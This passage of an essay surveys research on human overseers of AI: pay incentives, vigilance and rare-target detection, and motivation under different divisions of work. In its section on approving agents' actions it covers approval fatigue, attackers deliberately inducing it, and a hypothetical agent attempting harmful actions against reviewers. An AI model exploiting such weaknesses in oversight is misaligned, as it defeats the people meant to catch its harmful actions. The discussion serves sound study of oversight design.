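This has the same form as the bonus formula, but the company now pays on nearly every output. In the invented example, it would have to pay $20 for each correct output at a 1 percent error rate. An attentive overseer would earn $199,000 a month, and one who approved everything unread $198,000. At a 0.1 percent error rate, the figures would be $1,999,000 and $1,998,000. In both cases, only $1,000 of her pay rewards her for concentrating, and the rest rewards her for the AI's accuracy. The company can't recover the rest by charging her for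 the job, because Yin and colleagues assume, realistically, that payments can't be negative.

More complicated payment schemes don't solve this problem. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that rises with accuracy, including pay based on spot checks or on agreement with other reviewers, must grow without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. The minimum payment they establish for the general case grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral worker. If the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, that minimum rises by a factor of 1.5 instead of ten.

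The paradox therefore depends on what the company can observe. A bonus for caught errors avoids the runaway bill because it also uses information about whether the AI was wrong in the first place. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for catching errors that the company has planted, which works for a similar reason. Companies that can see only the finished work are most exposed to the paradox.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, which widens the gap in effort between the two. In their model, careful work always succeeds and minimal effort sometimes fails. To get careful work, the company must pay at least the extra effort divided by the chance that minimal effort fails. This is the same formula, k ÷ (p × D), with D equal to 1. The required pay rises here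 because k is larger, not because p is smaller as in Bastani and Cachon.

Companies may then replace well-paid jobs that require care with low-paid jobs that demand little, even when the former create more value overall. This hurts workers and can also reduce profits. An oversight job that consists of clicking "approve" would be one such bad job. A company legally required to appoint an overseer might find it the cheapest way to comply.

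### Deferring to the AI for good reasons

An overseer may let errors through even when she is a better judge than the AI. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer if

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

where the two probabilities are the chances of being right, and the reward and penalty are what she gets for a right answer and loses for a wrong one. If working out her own answer costs her $0.10 in effort, and the reward and penalty are $0.50 each, she will accept the AI's answer unless she is more than ten percentage points more accurate. Someone who would be right 95 percent of the time will defer to an AI that is right 86 percent of the time. Most people would call that automation bias, but in this model she has made no mistake about the AI's accuracy. She just has too little to gain from checking.

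Real overseers also have to guess the error rate. If it is 1 percent but an overseer believes it is 0.1 percent, a $20 bonus seems to pay her an average of one cent for ten cents' worth of effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect effort. It also describes work by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because of bias in how they verify its output. An overseer who checks less because she trusts the system also gets less evidence that her trust is misplaced.

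A company could raise the error rate among the items people see instead of raising the bonus. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They concluded that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and leave the others to people. Suppose the AI is unsure about 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. The error rate among them is 8 percent, so the minimum bonus falls from $20 to $2.50. The work would probably be more interesting too. But nobody would check the other 9,000 outputs, which contain the 20 errors in cases where the AI is confident. If these include the million-dollar errors, nobody would be checking the outputs where the company most needs oversight.

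### What workers want for putting up with a bad job

Highly skilled workers tend to get both better pay and better conditions, so economists can't measure compensating wages just by comparing pay in pleasant and unpleasant jobs. In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by asking 1,815 American workers to choose between hypothetical jobs with randomly varied conditions. Moving from the worst job to the best was worth as much to them as a 56 percent raise. The conditions included autonomy, the pace of work, physical demands and impact on society, so the figure covers far more than boredom. It suggests that an employer who ignores working conditions could have to pay much higher wages.

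The extra pay workers want for accepting a working condition varies a lot by condition. *Balancing the rota* reports a similar experiment in which registered nurses wanted about 29 percent more pay to work only nights instead of only days. They wanted about 6 percent more for an unpredictable schedule and about 5 percent more if they could only swap shifts instead of making three or four requests. The last two figures are roughly the extra pay they wanted for giving up timing autonomy. Robotaxis also need watching at night, and if remote operators felt as nurses do, a permanent night shift in the Austin job described earlier would need to pay about $7 an hour more than a day shift.

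Workers may also dislike a change in their job without thinking they deserve higher pay for it. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge workplaces that used human supervisors, AI or both to monitor safety. They expected job satisfaction to be 0.15 standard deviations lower under AI monitoring and 0.12 lower under the combined system, but their views on what the workers should earn barely changed. These workers were monitored by AI rather than overseeing it, and respondents judged what wage was fair, not the lowest wage someone would accept. Still, if people think about overseers in the same way, employers may feel little pressure to raise pay to make up for lower satisfaction.

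### The price of meaning and control

Economists commonly assume that effort is a burden and that workers need money to make up for it. Cassar and Meier (2018), in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, add a term for meaning, so that a worker's well-being is the value of her income, plus the meaning she gets from the work, minus the burden of her effort. Meaning depends on the organization's mission and on how well the job meets the three needs in self-determination theory, weighted by how much she cares about each. Working harder also produces more meaning in a meaningful job, but very little in a meaningless one.

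It matters whether an overseer finds meaning in watching or in catching errors. Suppose she feels that each careful check protects a patient, and that feeling is worth $0.06 to her. Her net cost of concentrating falls from $0.10 to $0.04, and the bonus she needs at a 0.1 percent error rate falls from $200 to $80. Suppose instead that she takes pride only in her catches, and each is worth $30 to her. At a 1 percent error rate, she will concentrate without a bonus. At 0.1 percent, her pride covers less than a sixth of the $200 she needs. Pride in catching errors therefore motivates her less as the AI improves, just as a fixed bonus does.

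Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, tested what happens when work seems pointless. They paid MIT students 55 cents to find pairs of letters on a sheet of paper, then 5 cents less for each further sheet, until the students chose to stop. One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. The experimenter put a second group's sheets on a pile without looking at them and shredded a third group's. The lowest wage that students would accept for a sheet averaged about 15 cents when the experimenter acknowledged their work, 26 cents when he ignored it and 28 cents when he shredded it. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

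In a second experiment, Harvard students built Lego figures for a falling rate of pay. Students built an average of 10.6 figures when the finished ones stayed on the desk, and 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart while the student built the next. The lowest pay the typical student would accept was about 40 percent higher in the second group. Faster builders made many more figures in the first group, but speed had little relation to output in the second, so being good at the task no longer gave people much reason to continue.

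An overseer who correctly approves thousands of outputs is in much the same position as the students whose sheets were ignored. A supervisor who looked over some of her checks and acknowledged them might make the job more bearable at little cost. But Ariely and colleagues studied students in short sessions and measured how long they were willing to work. The students who felt ignored wanted more money, but the researchers found no cheating on either the acknowledged or the ignored sheets.

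Other studies Cassar and Meier review suggest that meaning affects willingness to work more clearly than it affects quality. In one, online workers who learned they were labeling tumor cells to help researchers were more likely to take the job and labeled more images. In another, airline pilots could earn donations to charity by meeting fuel targets. Their job satisfaction rose by 6.5 percent, but they saved no more fuel than pilots who had only the targets. Cassar and Meier note that not everyone cares about meaning, and that appealing to it can backfire. In their own experiment, workers produced fewer advertising slogans after the company introduced a social incentive, which suggests that people may resent a good cause if they think their employer is using it to get more work out of them.

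People also value control over decisions. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it to someone else. They then asked the same participants to value the two options as plain gambles, with no decision attached. Most placed a higher value on the gamble that matched handing the decision over, so they had been accepting worse prospects to keep control.

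A doctor who used to make diagnoses and now watches an AI make them may want compensation for the loss of control, even if her pay and her patients' results are the same. A veto gives her back some control, but she has to use it to feel that control, which adds to the temptation to override the AI needlessly.

### Whether pay can solve the problem

The usual economic view is that dull oversight is like night work or heavy lifting. Some people mind it less than others, and an employer can pay those who take it enough to make up for the dullness. If an informed worker with other options accepts the job at that wage, it is hard to say that the job has harmed her overall. On this view, an employer should improve the job only when that costs less than paying the compensating wage and replacing the people who leave. An employer who does this respects the preferences of workers who would rather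 have the money than more interesting work.

A flat pay supplement is a good way to address the harm to the overseer, provided that she knew what the job would be like and could have worked elsewhere. It is less effective against the risk of missed errors, because a fixed $1,000 a month does not enter the condition p × D × b ≥ k. The supplement may attract more capable people and keep them longer. Fear of losing a well-paid job may also make them more careful, but only if the employer can find out when they miss an error.

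Bonuses give overseers a reason to concentrate, and Laux and colleagues have run an experiment on such incentives. But a bonus can't do much for an overseer who is already trying to concentrate and failing. If fatigue halves D from 0.5 to 0.25, the minimum bonus doubles, to $40 at a 1 percent error rate and $400 at 0.1 percent. If trying harder doesn't help her catch more errors, no bonus is large enough.

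The employer could instead spend the $1,000 on relief staff. At $7,200 for a full-time month, the money would buy about 23 hours of another overseer's time, enough to give the first overseer a break of roughly an hour each working day. If those breaks raised detection from 50 to 55 percent, they would save $2,500 a month at the 1 percent error rate. The overseer might still prefer the money, since other people would get most of the benefit of the errors she caught.

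## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

An overseer can miss an error because her attention fails or because she has stopped trying. An employer needs to know which it is before deciding whether to offer breaks or bonuses. Psychologists have run experiments on detection since the 1940s, mostly with tasks unrelated to AI.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how tank crews can stay alert, describes these aircrews as extensively trained and obviously motivated. Even so, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

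Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock-like dial in single steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later studies with many different tasks, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If the same is true of AI oversight, the accuracy of someone watching a live feed will reach its lowest level within about 35 minutes.

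*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decrement with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it. These results suggest a loss of attention rather than of motivation. But an appeal is a weak way to change motivation, and Mackworth's observers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

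### Noticing less or reporting less

A lower detection rate doesn't prove that people have become worse at noticing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how sure she has to be before she reports one. Sensitivity, written d′, is

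d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an overseer catches 84 percent of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 16 percent of good ones. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later she catches only 50 percent, but she wrongly flags only about 2 percent. Her d′ is 0 − (−2), which is still 2. She can tell good outputs from bad ones as well as before, but she now wants stronger evidence before she speaks up.

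Many vigilance studies show this pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that people may learn how rare the targets are, and that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. But *The vigilance decrement* notes that someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so her hits and false alarms both fall, which looks much like a stricter criterion in the data.

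An overseer may miss errors because she has learned that the AI is nearly always right and has adjusted to that, rather than because she is tired or unmotivated. Showing her the errors she missed might change what she has learned, but a break would not.

### The strain of watching

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that vigilance tasks are mentally demanding. Psychologists had long considered these tasks undemanding and blamed the decline in performance over time on falling arousal. The review found, from physiological measurements and people's own reports, that vigilance tasks reduce engagement and increase distress, and that both effects grow as the task gets harder.

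People also rate monitoring as demanding on workload questionnaires. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites an average workload score of 52 for 174 monitoring-type tasks, compared with about 42 for driving a car. In its own analysis of patient monitoring, workload scores were about 55 with conventional displays and 40 with displays designed to make a patient's condition easier to grasp. The strain of monitoring therefore depends partly on the display.

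These studies directly measured some of the negative effects on overseers, which most detection experiments do not. They still don't show that those effects cause the misses. A hard monitoring task could lower engagement and detection separately, in which case raising engagement would not improve detection. Helton and Russell (2015) describe the leading theory, which attributes the decrement to a loss of specific mental resources, not willpower. If that is right, overseers can get worse at catching errors even while they remain motivated.

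### Ironies of automation

A break won't restore a lost skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

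Bainbridge's argument is about ability, and its relevance to motivation is only inferred. Mitchell and colleagues think it applies to AI agents, because people who delegate a task have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge of the subject. Newcomers may be worse off than experts, since they may never acquire the skills needed to judge the agent's work. This kind of decline in ability would take months or years, so an hour-long experiment would miss it.

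### Rare targets

The signals in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment. A scan or an AI-written report stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so she can't miss an error just by looking away at the wrong time. But even when targets stay visible, people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent.

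Many real searches involve even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

Wolfe and Van Wert attribute the effect to two causes. When people rarely find a target, they give up sooner on each display, and they also want stronger evidence before they report one. Making them slow down has not worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven changes Wolfe and colleagues tried raised detection. That change was to insert bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the ordinary trials, and it also produced more false alarms.

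Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Once the researchers accounted for these answers, information about how rare the targets were often did not improve their predictions of who would miss one.

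Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, and their caution is justified. They randomly assigned people to rare or frequent targets, but they couldn't randomly assign mind wandering, and they relied on people's own reports of it. They also didn't measure motivation, so it is unclear whether people's minds wandered despite their best efforts or because they had decided that the task wasn't worth their attention.

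### Does motivating people help?

Kunar and colleagues varied people's motivation in five small experiments with 20 people per group. Participants had no medical training. Most looked for cancer in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained it, and the other participants searched for letters. Each row of the table compares a motivated group with one that did the same task without the added feedback, pledge or appeal.

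| What the researchers did | Task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told people they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people miss 20% | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
| Told people that their misses and false alarms were both unusually high | Mammograms | No clear change | More |
| Had people sign a pledge to do their best | Letters | Fewer | No clear change |
| Had people sign the same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
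| Told people that careful searching might help to save lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change |

So appeals can work, although Mackworth's results might suggest otherwise. Kunar and colleagues think the pledge failed with mammograms because people looking for cancer already wanted to do well, but the appeal to saving lives reduced misses in the same task. Each group had 20 people, so some of this inconsistency may be due to chance.

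The first experiment is the most interesting for oversight because the researchers also asked people how motivated they felt, and ranking the groups by their answers would have wrongly predicted how well they detected cancers. Those who heard the false bad news rated their motivation at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for people who got no feedback and 4.8 for those told they were doing better than average. The group that felt least motivated missed the fewest cancers, and the group that felt most motivated did no better than people without feedback.

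These results don't show that discouraging overseers makes them safer. The discouraging feedback didn't improve people's sensitivity. They spent longer on images without a cancer and became more willing to report a cancer, which in a real clinic would mean calling back more healthy women. The feedback was also deliberately false, and overseers would presumably realize this in time.

Money can also help people find rare targets. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment by Navalpakkam and others in which rewards for correct answers and penalties for misses reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had more influence on where people directed their effort.

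### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less carefully when they have better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for a software job based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested respondents' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a nearly perfect AI, or one that was right about 85 or 75 percent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

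The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results below are for the other 32 and come from adding his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters spent much longer on each application with the 75 percent AI than with the 85 percent AI, but their yes-or-no decisions were about equally accurate (p ≈ 0.5). The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions comes from a score that also reflected recruiters' confidence, where the difference was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

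Recruiters with the 85 percent AI worked at almost the same speed as those with no AI, while those with the 75 percent AI worked more slowly. Recruiters in every group opened about eight pieces of information per application. The working times don't quite fit the suggestion in the paper's title that good AI made recruiters less attentive. Instead, the worse AI seems to have made them more suspicious.

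Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more damaging criticism that recruiters relied on the 85 percent AI too little. It would have scored 85 percent by itself, but the result with a recruiter in charge was 74 percent. Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described one system as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other as having performed "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have changed how recruiters behaved as much as the AI's accuracy did.

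Dell'Acqua's averages also imply a rough detection rate. When the choice is yes or no, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Recruiters overrode the 85 percent accurate AI on about 26 applications in 100. Their final accuracy was 74 percent, so they must have corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and reversed about 18 of its correct recommendations. By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and reversed 23 correct recommendations.

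A detection rate of 95 percent seems too high for people who were right only 72 percent of the time without help, so these figures may not be entirely consistent. Still, the worse AI probably raised the detection rate, mainly because recruiters overrode it so often. A higher rate would be useful where a missed error is a disaster and a false alarm does little harm, but here it barely increased the number of correct hiring decisions.

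Dell'Acqua's experiment recorded time and clicks, from which motivation can only be inferred. Every recruiter could earn the same accuracy bonus of up to $20, so the experiment can't show what more pay would have done. Dell'Acqua did ask recruiters afterward whether they had enjoyed the task, felt responsible for their decisions and liked having control over the quality of their work, but his paper doesn't report their answers. He explains that recruiters have less to gain from effort when the AI is better, so trying less would be a reasonable loss of motivation. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers also behaved this way when the AI was confident.

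### Rules, standards and a bonus

An overseer may also be alert and willing but unsure what counts as an error. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) paid 307 online workers to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group got a standard, which said only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. A second got detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got incomplete rules. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

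Workers given the full rules were right 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for those given incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for those given the standard. The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2 to 80.1 percent, although it made workers try harder and spend 27 percent longer on each photograph. Without clear rules, the extra time improved accuracy little, and the bonus made a statistically significant difference only among workers who had the full rules.

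The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the rules, because one of the researchers had decided the correct answers by applying them. A worker given the standard who reasonably judged that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail would have been marked wrong. The bonus was also a weak incentive. Someone who was right 75 percent of the time already had about a 53 percent chance of winning it, and two more percentage points of accuracy raised that chance only to about 59 percent, an increase worth 18 pence on average.

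Laux and colleagues varied pay but did not measure motivation. They assumed that pay affected it and that nobody found the task very interesting. Workers given rules reported trouble with 14 photographs on average, compared with 18 for those given the standard, and were more likely to say that their instructions had helped a lot. The detailed rules seem to have made the job easier, although one might expect them to make it worse by leaving workers less discretion. However, nobody asked the workers about autonomy, and people who welcome rules for five minutes could find them stifling over a year.

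The workers labeled photographs rather than checking an AI's labels, and half of the entrances were barrier-free, so they weren't looking for anything rare. The result applies best to overseers like the tutors who didn't know what a good answer from their AI should look like.

### Approving what AI agents do

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they act, and after enough requests the person may click "approve" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue and consider it one of the ways overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their position paper reports no experiments.

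*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two companies that make agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose. A company can see how often its users approve requests, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Companies could get better evidence by inserting some harmful requests and counting the ones users reject.

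*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions a month. If the system asks a reviewer about only the most suspicious actions, it might show her eight of the ten. If she reads each request carefully and rejects 90 percent of the harmful ones, she stops about seven. If the system asks about every action, all ten reach her, but if she has got used to clicking "approve" and catches only half, she stops five. Asking about everything is safer only if she catches more than 72 percent of the harmful actions. These numbers are invented, and the real answer depends on how quickly people tire.

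The word "fatigue" suggests a failure of attention, which is an inference. A reviewer might be worn out, but she might also have learned that requests are almost always harmless, or just want the agent to finish. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person approving an agent's actions is often the one who gave it the task, so every careful check delays her own work. This is a conflict of interest that rest would not remove.

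Researchers could test these explanations by planting harmful requests and giving some reviewers a break, others a bonus for each catch, and others a short run of frequent harmful requests with feedback. If the break restored detection, the problem would be attention. If only the bonus did, the problem would be motivation. If the run of harmful requests worked best, reviewers had probably come to expect too few of them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the break supports self-control and the bonus supports fitting intentions.

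### What short sessions leave out

Laux and colleagues' workers finished in under five minutes on average, and Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for an hour. Participants in both experiments worked too briefly to tire of the job, lose skills or resign. They also had no colleagues to let down and no reputation with an employer to protect, although freelance recruiters do care about their ratings. Asking them about job satisfaction would not mean much, because they did the work only for an experiment.

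Researchers also tend to exclude the people an employer would worry about most. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, though he says that including them gives consistent results. Dewis and colleagues recruited only people whose earlier work other researchers had nearly always approved, then excluded anyone who spent more than a minute on a single display. These exclusions are sensible ways to get clean data about searching, but they make it harder to learn how often an ordinary worker stops paying attention during a shift.

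Very rare errors are hard to study because each participant must review so many cases. Kunar and colleagues needed 500 mammograms to show each person 20 cancers. At the rate found in breast screening, they would have needed at least 5,000. Almost no laboratory could run a similar experiment on an AI system that makes a serious error once in 10,000 outputs. Miss rates measured at frequencies of 4 or 10 percent may be a poor guide to miss rates for errors that rare.

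Laboratory results could also make oversight look worse than it is. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding a real cancer matters to them. Students in an experiment know that missing a cancer pasted onto an old image harms nobody.

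## Experiments on how supervising AI affects motivation

A detection rate is a poor guide to whether an overseer finds the work absorbing or dull, so other researchers have compared how people feel about working with AI under different arrangements. Few of their participants were overseers in the strict sense of having the job of catching the AI's mistakes. Some wrote stories or emails with an AI's help, some trained for a quality control task, and others only rated a job that the researchers described to them.

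### Supervisor or teammate

In *The Soul of Work* (2024), Shadan Sadeghian and colleagues used an online experiment on planning hospital nurses' shifts to test whether the division of labor between a person and an AI system changes how meaningful the work seems and how accountable the person feels. According to the University of Siegen's *Prof. Dr. Shadan Sadeghian*, people found the work more meaningful, felt more responsible for the results and were more satisfied when the AI was their teammate. Sadeghian contrasts this with the tendency to treat AI as "an instrument that we supervise." According to *The New Social Image* (2026), the work became less meaningful when the AI was the person's superior.

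It makes sense that people dislike taking orders from an AI system. It is more surprising that they prefer being its teammate to being its supervisor, because a supervisor has more authority. One explanation is that a teammate makes part of the shift plan, while a supervisor only judges a plan the AI has made. In the job characteristics model, the supervisor's work therefore has less task identity. She may not feel that the plan is hers, even though the hospital can hold her accountable for it.

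The word "teammate" also suggests a friendlier relationship, which may have made the job sound better regardless of how the work was divided. An employer would need to know whether the relationship or the division of work matters, because a new job title and a more conversational interface might be enough to improve the relationship, but changing the division of work means giving some of it back to the person.

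An earlier experiment by Sadeghian and Marc Hassenzahl, reported in "The Artificial Colleague," suggests that the share of the work does matter. They asked 104 knowledge workers, such as programmers and scientists, to evaluate a fictional scenario in which they organized a meeting and prepared its content. For some participants, an AI system took over part of this work. Most participants wanted to keep the tasks they considered important and meaningful. Someone who hates booking rooms might therefore be happy to supervise an AI that books them, but much less happy to supervise one that prepares what she is going to say. Sadeghian gives the example of journalists who used to write articles and might in future check AI-written articles for accuracy.

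Making the AI a teammate could improve a nurse manager's job but weaken her oversight. Baum and Laux argue that someone who takes part in a process lacks the distance to judge it, and a manager who drafted half the staffing plan herself may be inclined to defend it. She may also feel responsible for the plan without noticing that it leaves a ward short of staff on Sunday night.

### Approving what the AI writes

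Some of the students studied by Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had a role much like that of someone who only approves an AI's work. The 285 participants wrote a 1,000-word story without AI, then another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the second day of the study. Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned them to one of three ways of using it:

- In "Human Confirmation," the AI came up with the idea, outlined the story, drafted it and edited it. The student prompted the AI and accepted or rejected what it produced, but was not allowed to contribute ideas.
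- In "Human Creativity," the student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- In "Copilot," the student and the AI worked together at every stage.

On the second day, students in the Human Confirmation group found the writing process less satisfying, less flexible and less effective than the other students did. Their average rating for flexibility was 4.31 out of 7, down from 5.10 when they wrote without AI. The other groups showed no comparable fall. The Human Confirmation group also credited the AI with more of the story than the other groups did, but was less satisfied with its help. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story," and students in this group expressed less pride in the result in their essays.

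The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than this suggests. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's ratings had changed since the first day, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The second-day comparison is still fair, because students were randomly assigned to groups. Subtracting the first day's ratings can also add noise if students' ratings on the two days are only weakly correlated. But a large effect would probably have shown up in both comparisons.

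Readers' ratings of the stories' overall quality also changed less favorably under Human Confirmation than under Copilot, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The rules stopped students from fixing a dull plot, which could have lowered quality even if they had enjoyed themselves, so this result doesn't show that unhappiness led them to approve worse stories. Most overseers have more freedom to correct an output than these students had.

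Students who had written better stories on the first day did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other two arrangements. An approval role gave them little chance to use their skill. The same may be true of a senior radiologist or programmer whose job is reduced to accepting or rejecting AI output, although judging a scan requires more expertise than approving someone else's story.

Hosanagar and Ahn expect the gap in satisfaction to persist as AI improves, because people want to exercise agency and judgment. Better models might still narrow it, since students complained that the AI's writing was "generic" and "flat," and newer models write much better than ChatGPT 3.5. But better writing would also leave the person approving it with even less to do. Hosanagar and Ahn add that Human Confirmation may suit routine work that gives people no satisfaction anyway. For example, someone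 who approves invoices instead of typing them in loses no creative work.

Passive use of AI may also reduce self-efficacy. According to Penn State, a study of about 270 professionals found that copying and pasting AI answers can make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. An overseer who approves everything unread is in a similar position because her work gives her no evidence of her own ability. Unlike these professionals, she never had to produce the answer herself, so she may take its quality less personally.

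Just believing that AI did the work can make a task seem slightly less worthwhile. Brookings reports an experiment in which some people saw creative work labeled as AI-made and others saw it labeled as human-made. Those who saw the AI label found the task less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations, and were 3.4 percentage points less willing to contribute a slogan of their own. Only 26 percent of participants contributed one, so this is a relative difference of about 13 percent. The effect on meaning is very small, but the slogan result is useful because it measures behavior as well as reported feelings. An overseer usually can't decline to take part, but if she reacts in the same way, she might check less carefully.

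### Going back to work without AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) reported four studies in *Scientific Reports* in which more than 3,500 participants did office tasks such as brainstorming, drafting emails and writing performance reviews. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for their first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided.

AI improved the work, making performance reviews longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails warmer. But when people then moved to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by an average of 20 percent, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, an article for managers by Wu and colleagues. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same in people who never used AI. On a seven-point scale, for example,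 an 11 percent fall would take a motivation rating from 5 to about 4.5, and a 20 percent rise would take a boredom rating from 2.5 to 3.

These figures describe what happens after people collaborate with AI, so they don't show that overseeing AI is boring. Wu and colleagues' participants used AI to produce something, and their motivation fell when they moved on to a task without it. They weren't responsible for monitoring the AI or reducing the risk of harm, and they could judge a draft simply by whether they liked it.

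The results are more relevant to people who oversee AI alongside other work. A radiologist might audit an AI tool's diagnoses in the morning and read scans by herself in the afternoon. If she reacts as Wu and colleagues' participants did, the auditing would make her afternoon work duller, and a survey about the auditing alone would not detect this. But reading a scan is more demanding than drafting an email, and she may find it a relief after the auditing.

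Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating ones, and that people feel less in control of the result. The loss of control doesn't fit the timing very well, because people's motivation fell when they went back to working alone, which is also when their sense of control recovered. Self-determination theory would predict that motivation rises with control.

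A contrast effect seems more likely, because writing an email alone may feel slow just after a machine has written one in seconds. If so, the effect would matter less to full-time overseers, who seldom return to unaided work. Wu and colleagues recommend doing demanding solo work early in the day and AI-supported tasks later. This should help if contrast is the problem, at least until solo work resumes the next morning. They also warn that low motivation could lead to burnout over time, which is possible, but people might also get used to switching.

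### When to let people overrule the AI

An employer who trains new overseers has to decide when to let them overrule the AI. Having newcomers follow it until they know the job could make them less motivated and slower to learn.

Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong gave 161 people online tasks that simulated jobs in which AI helps make decisions. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) reports that people who could overrule the AI early on became more motivated and better able to understand complex tasks. Delaying this freedom hurt motivation. People learned fastest when they had early freedom and incentive pay. Ma attributes this to the effort they put into the final decision and their growing understanding of how the AI reached its own.

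Ma points out that people who get this freedom earlier also get more chances to use it. The benefit may therefore come from the amount of practice as much as from its timing. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone the same number of chances to overrule decisions, but at different stages.

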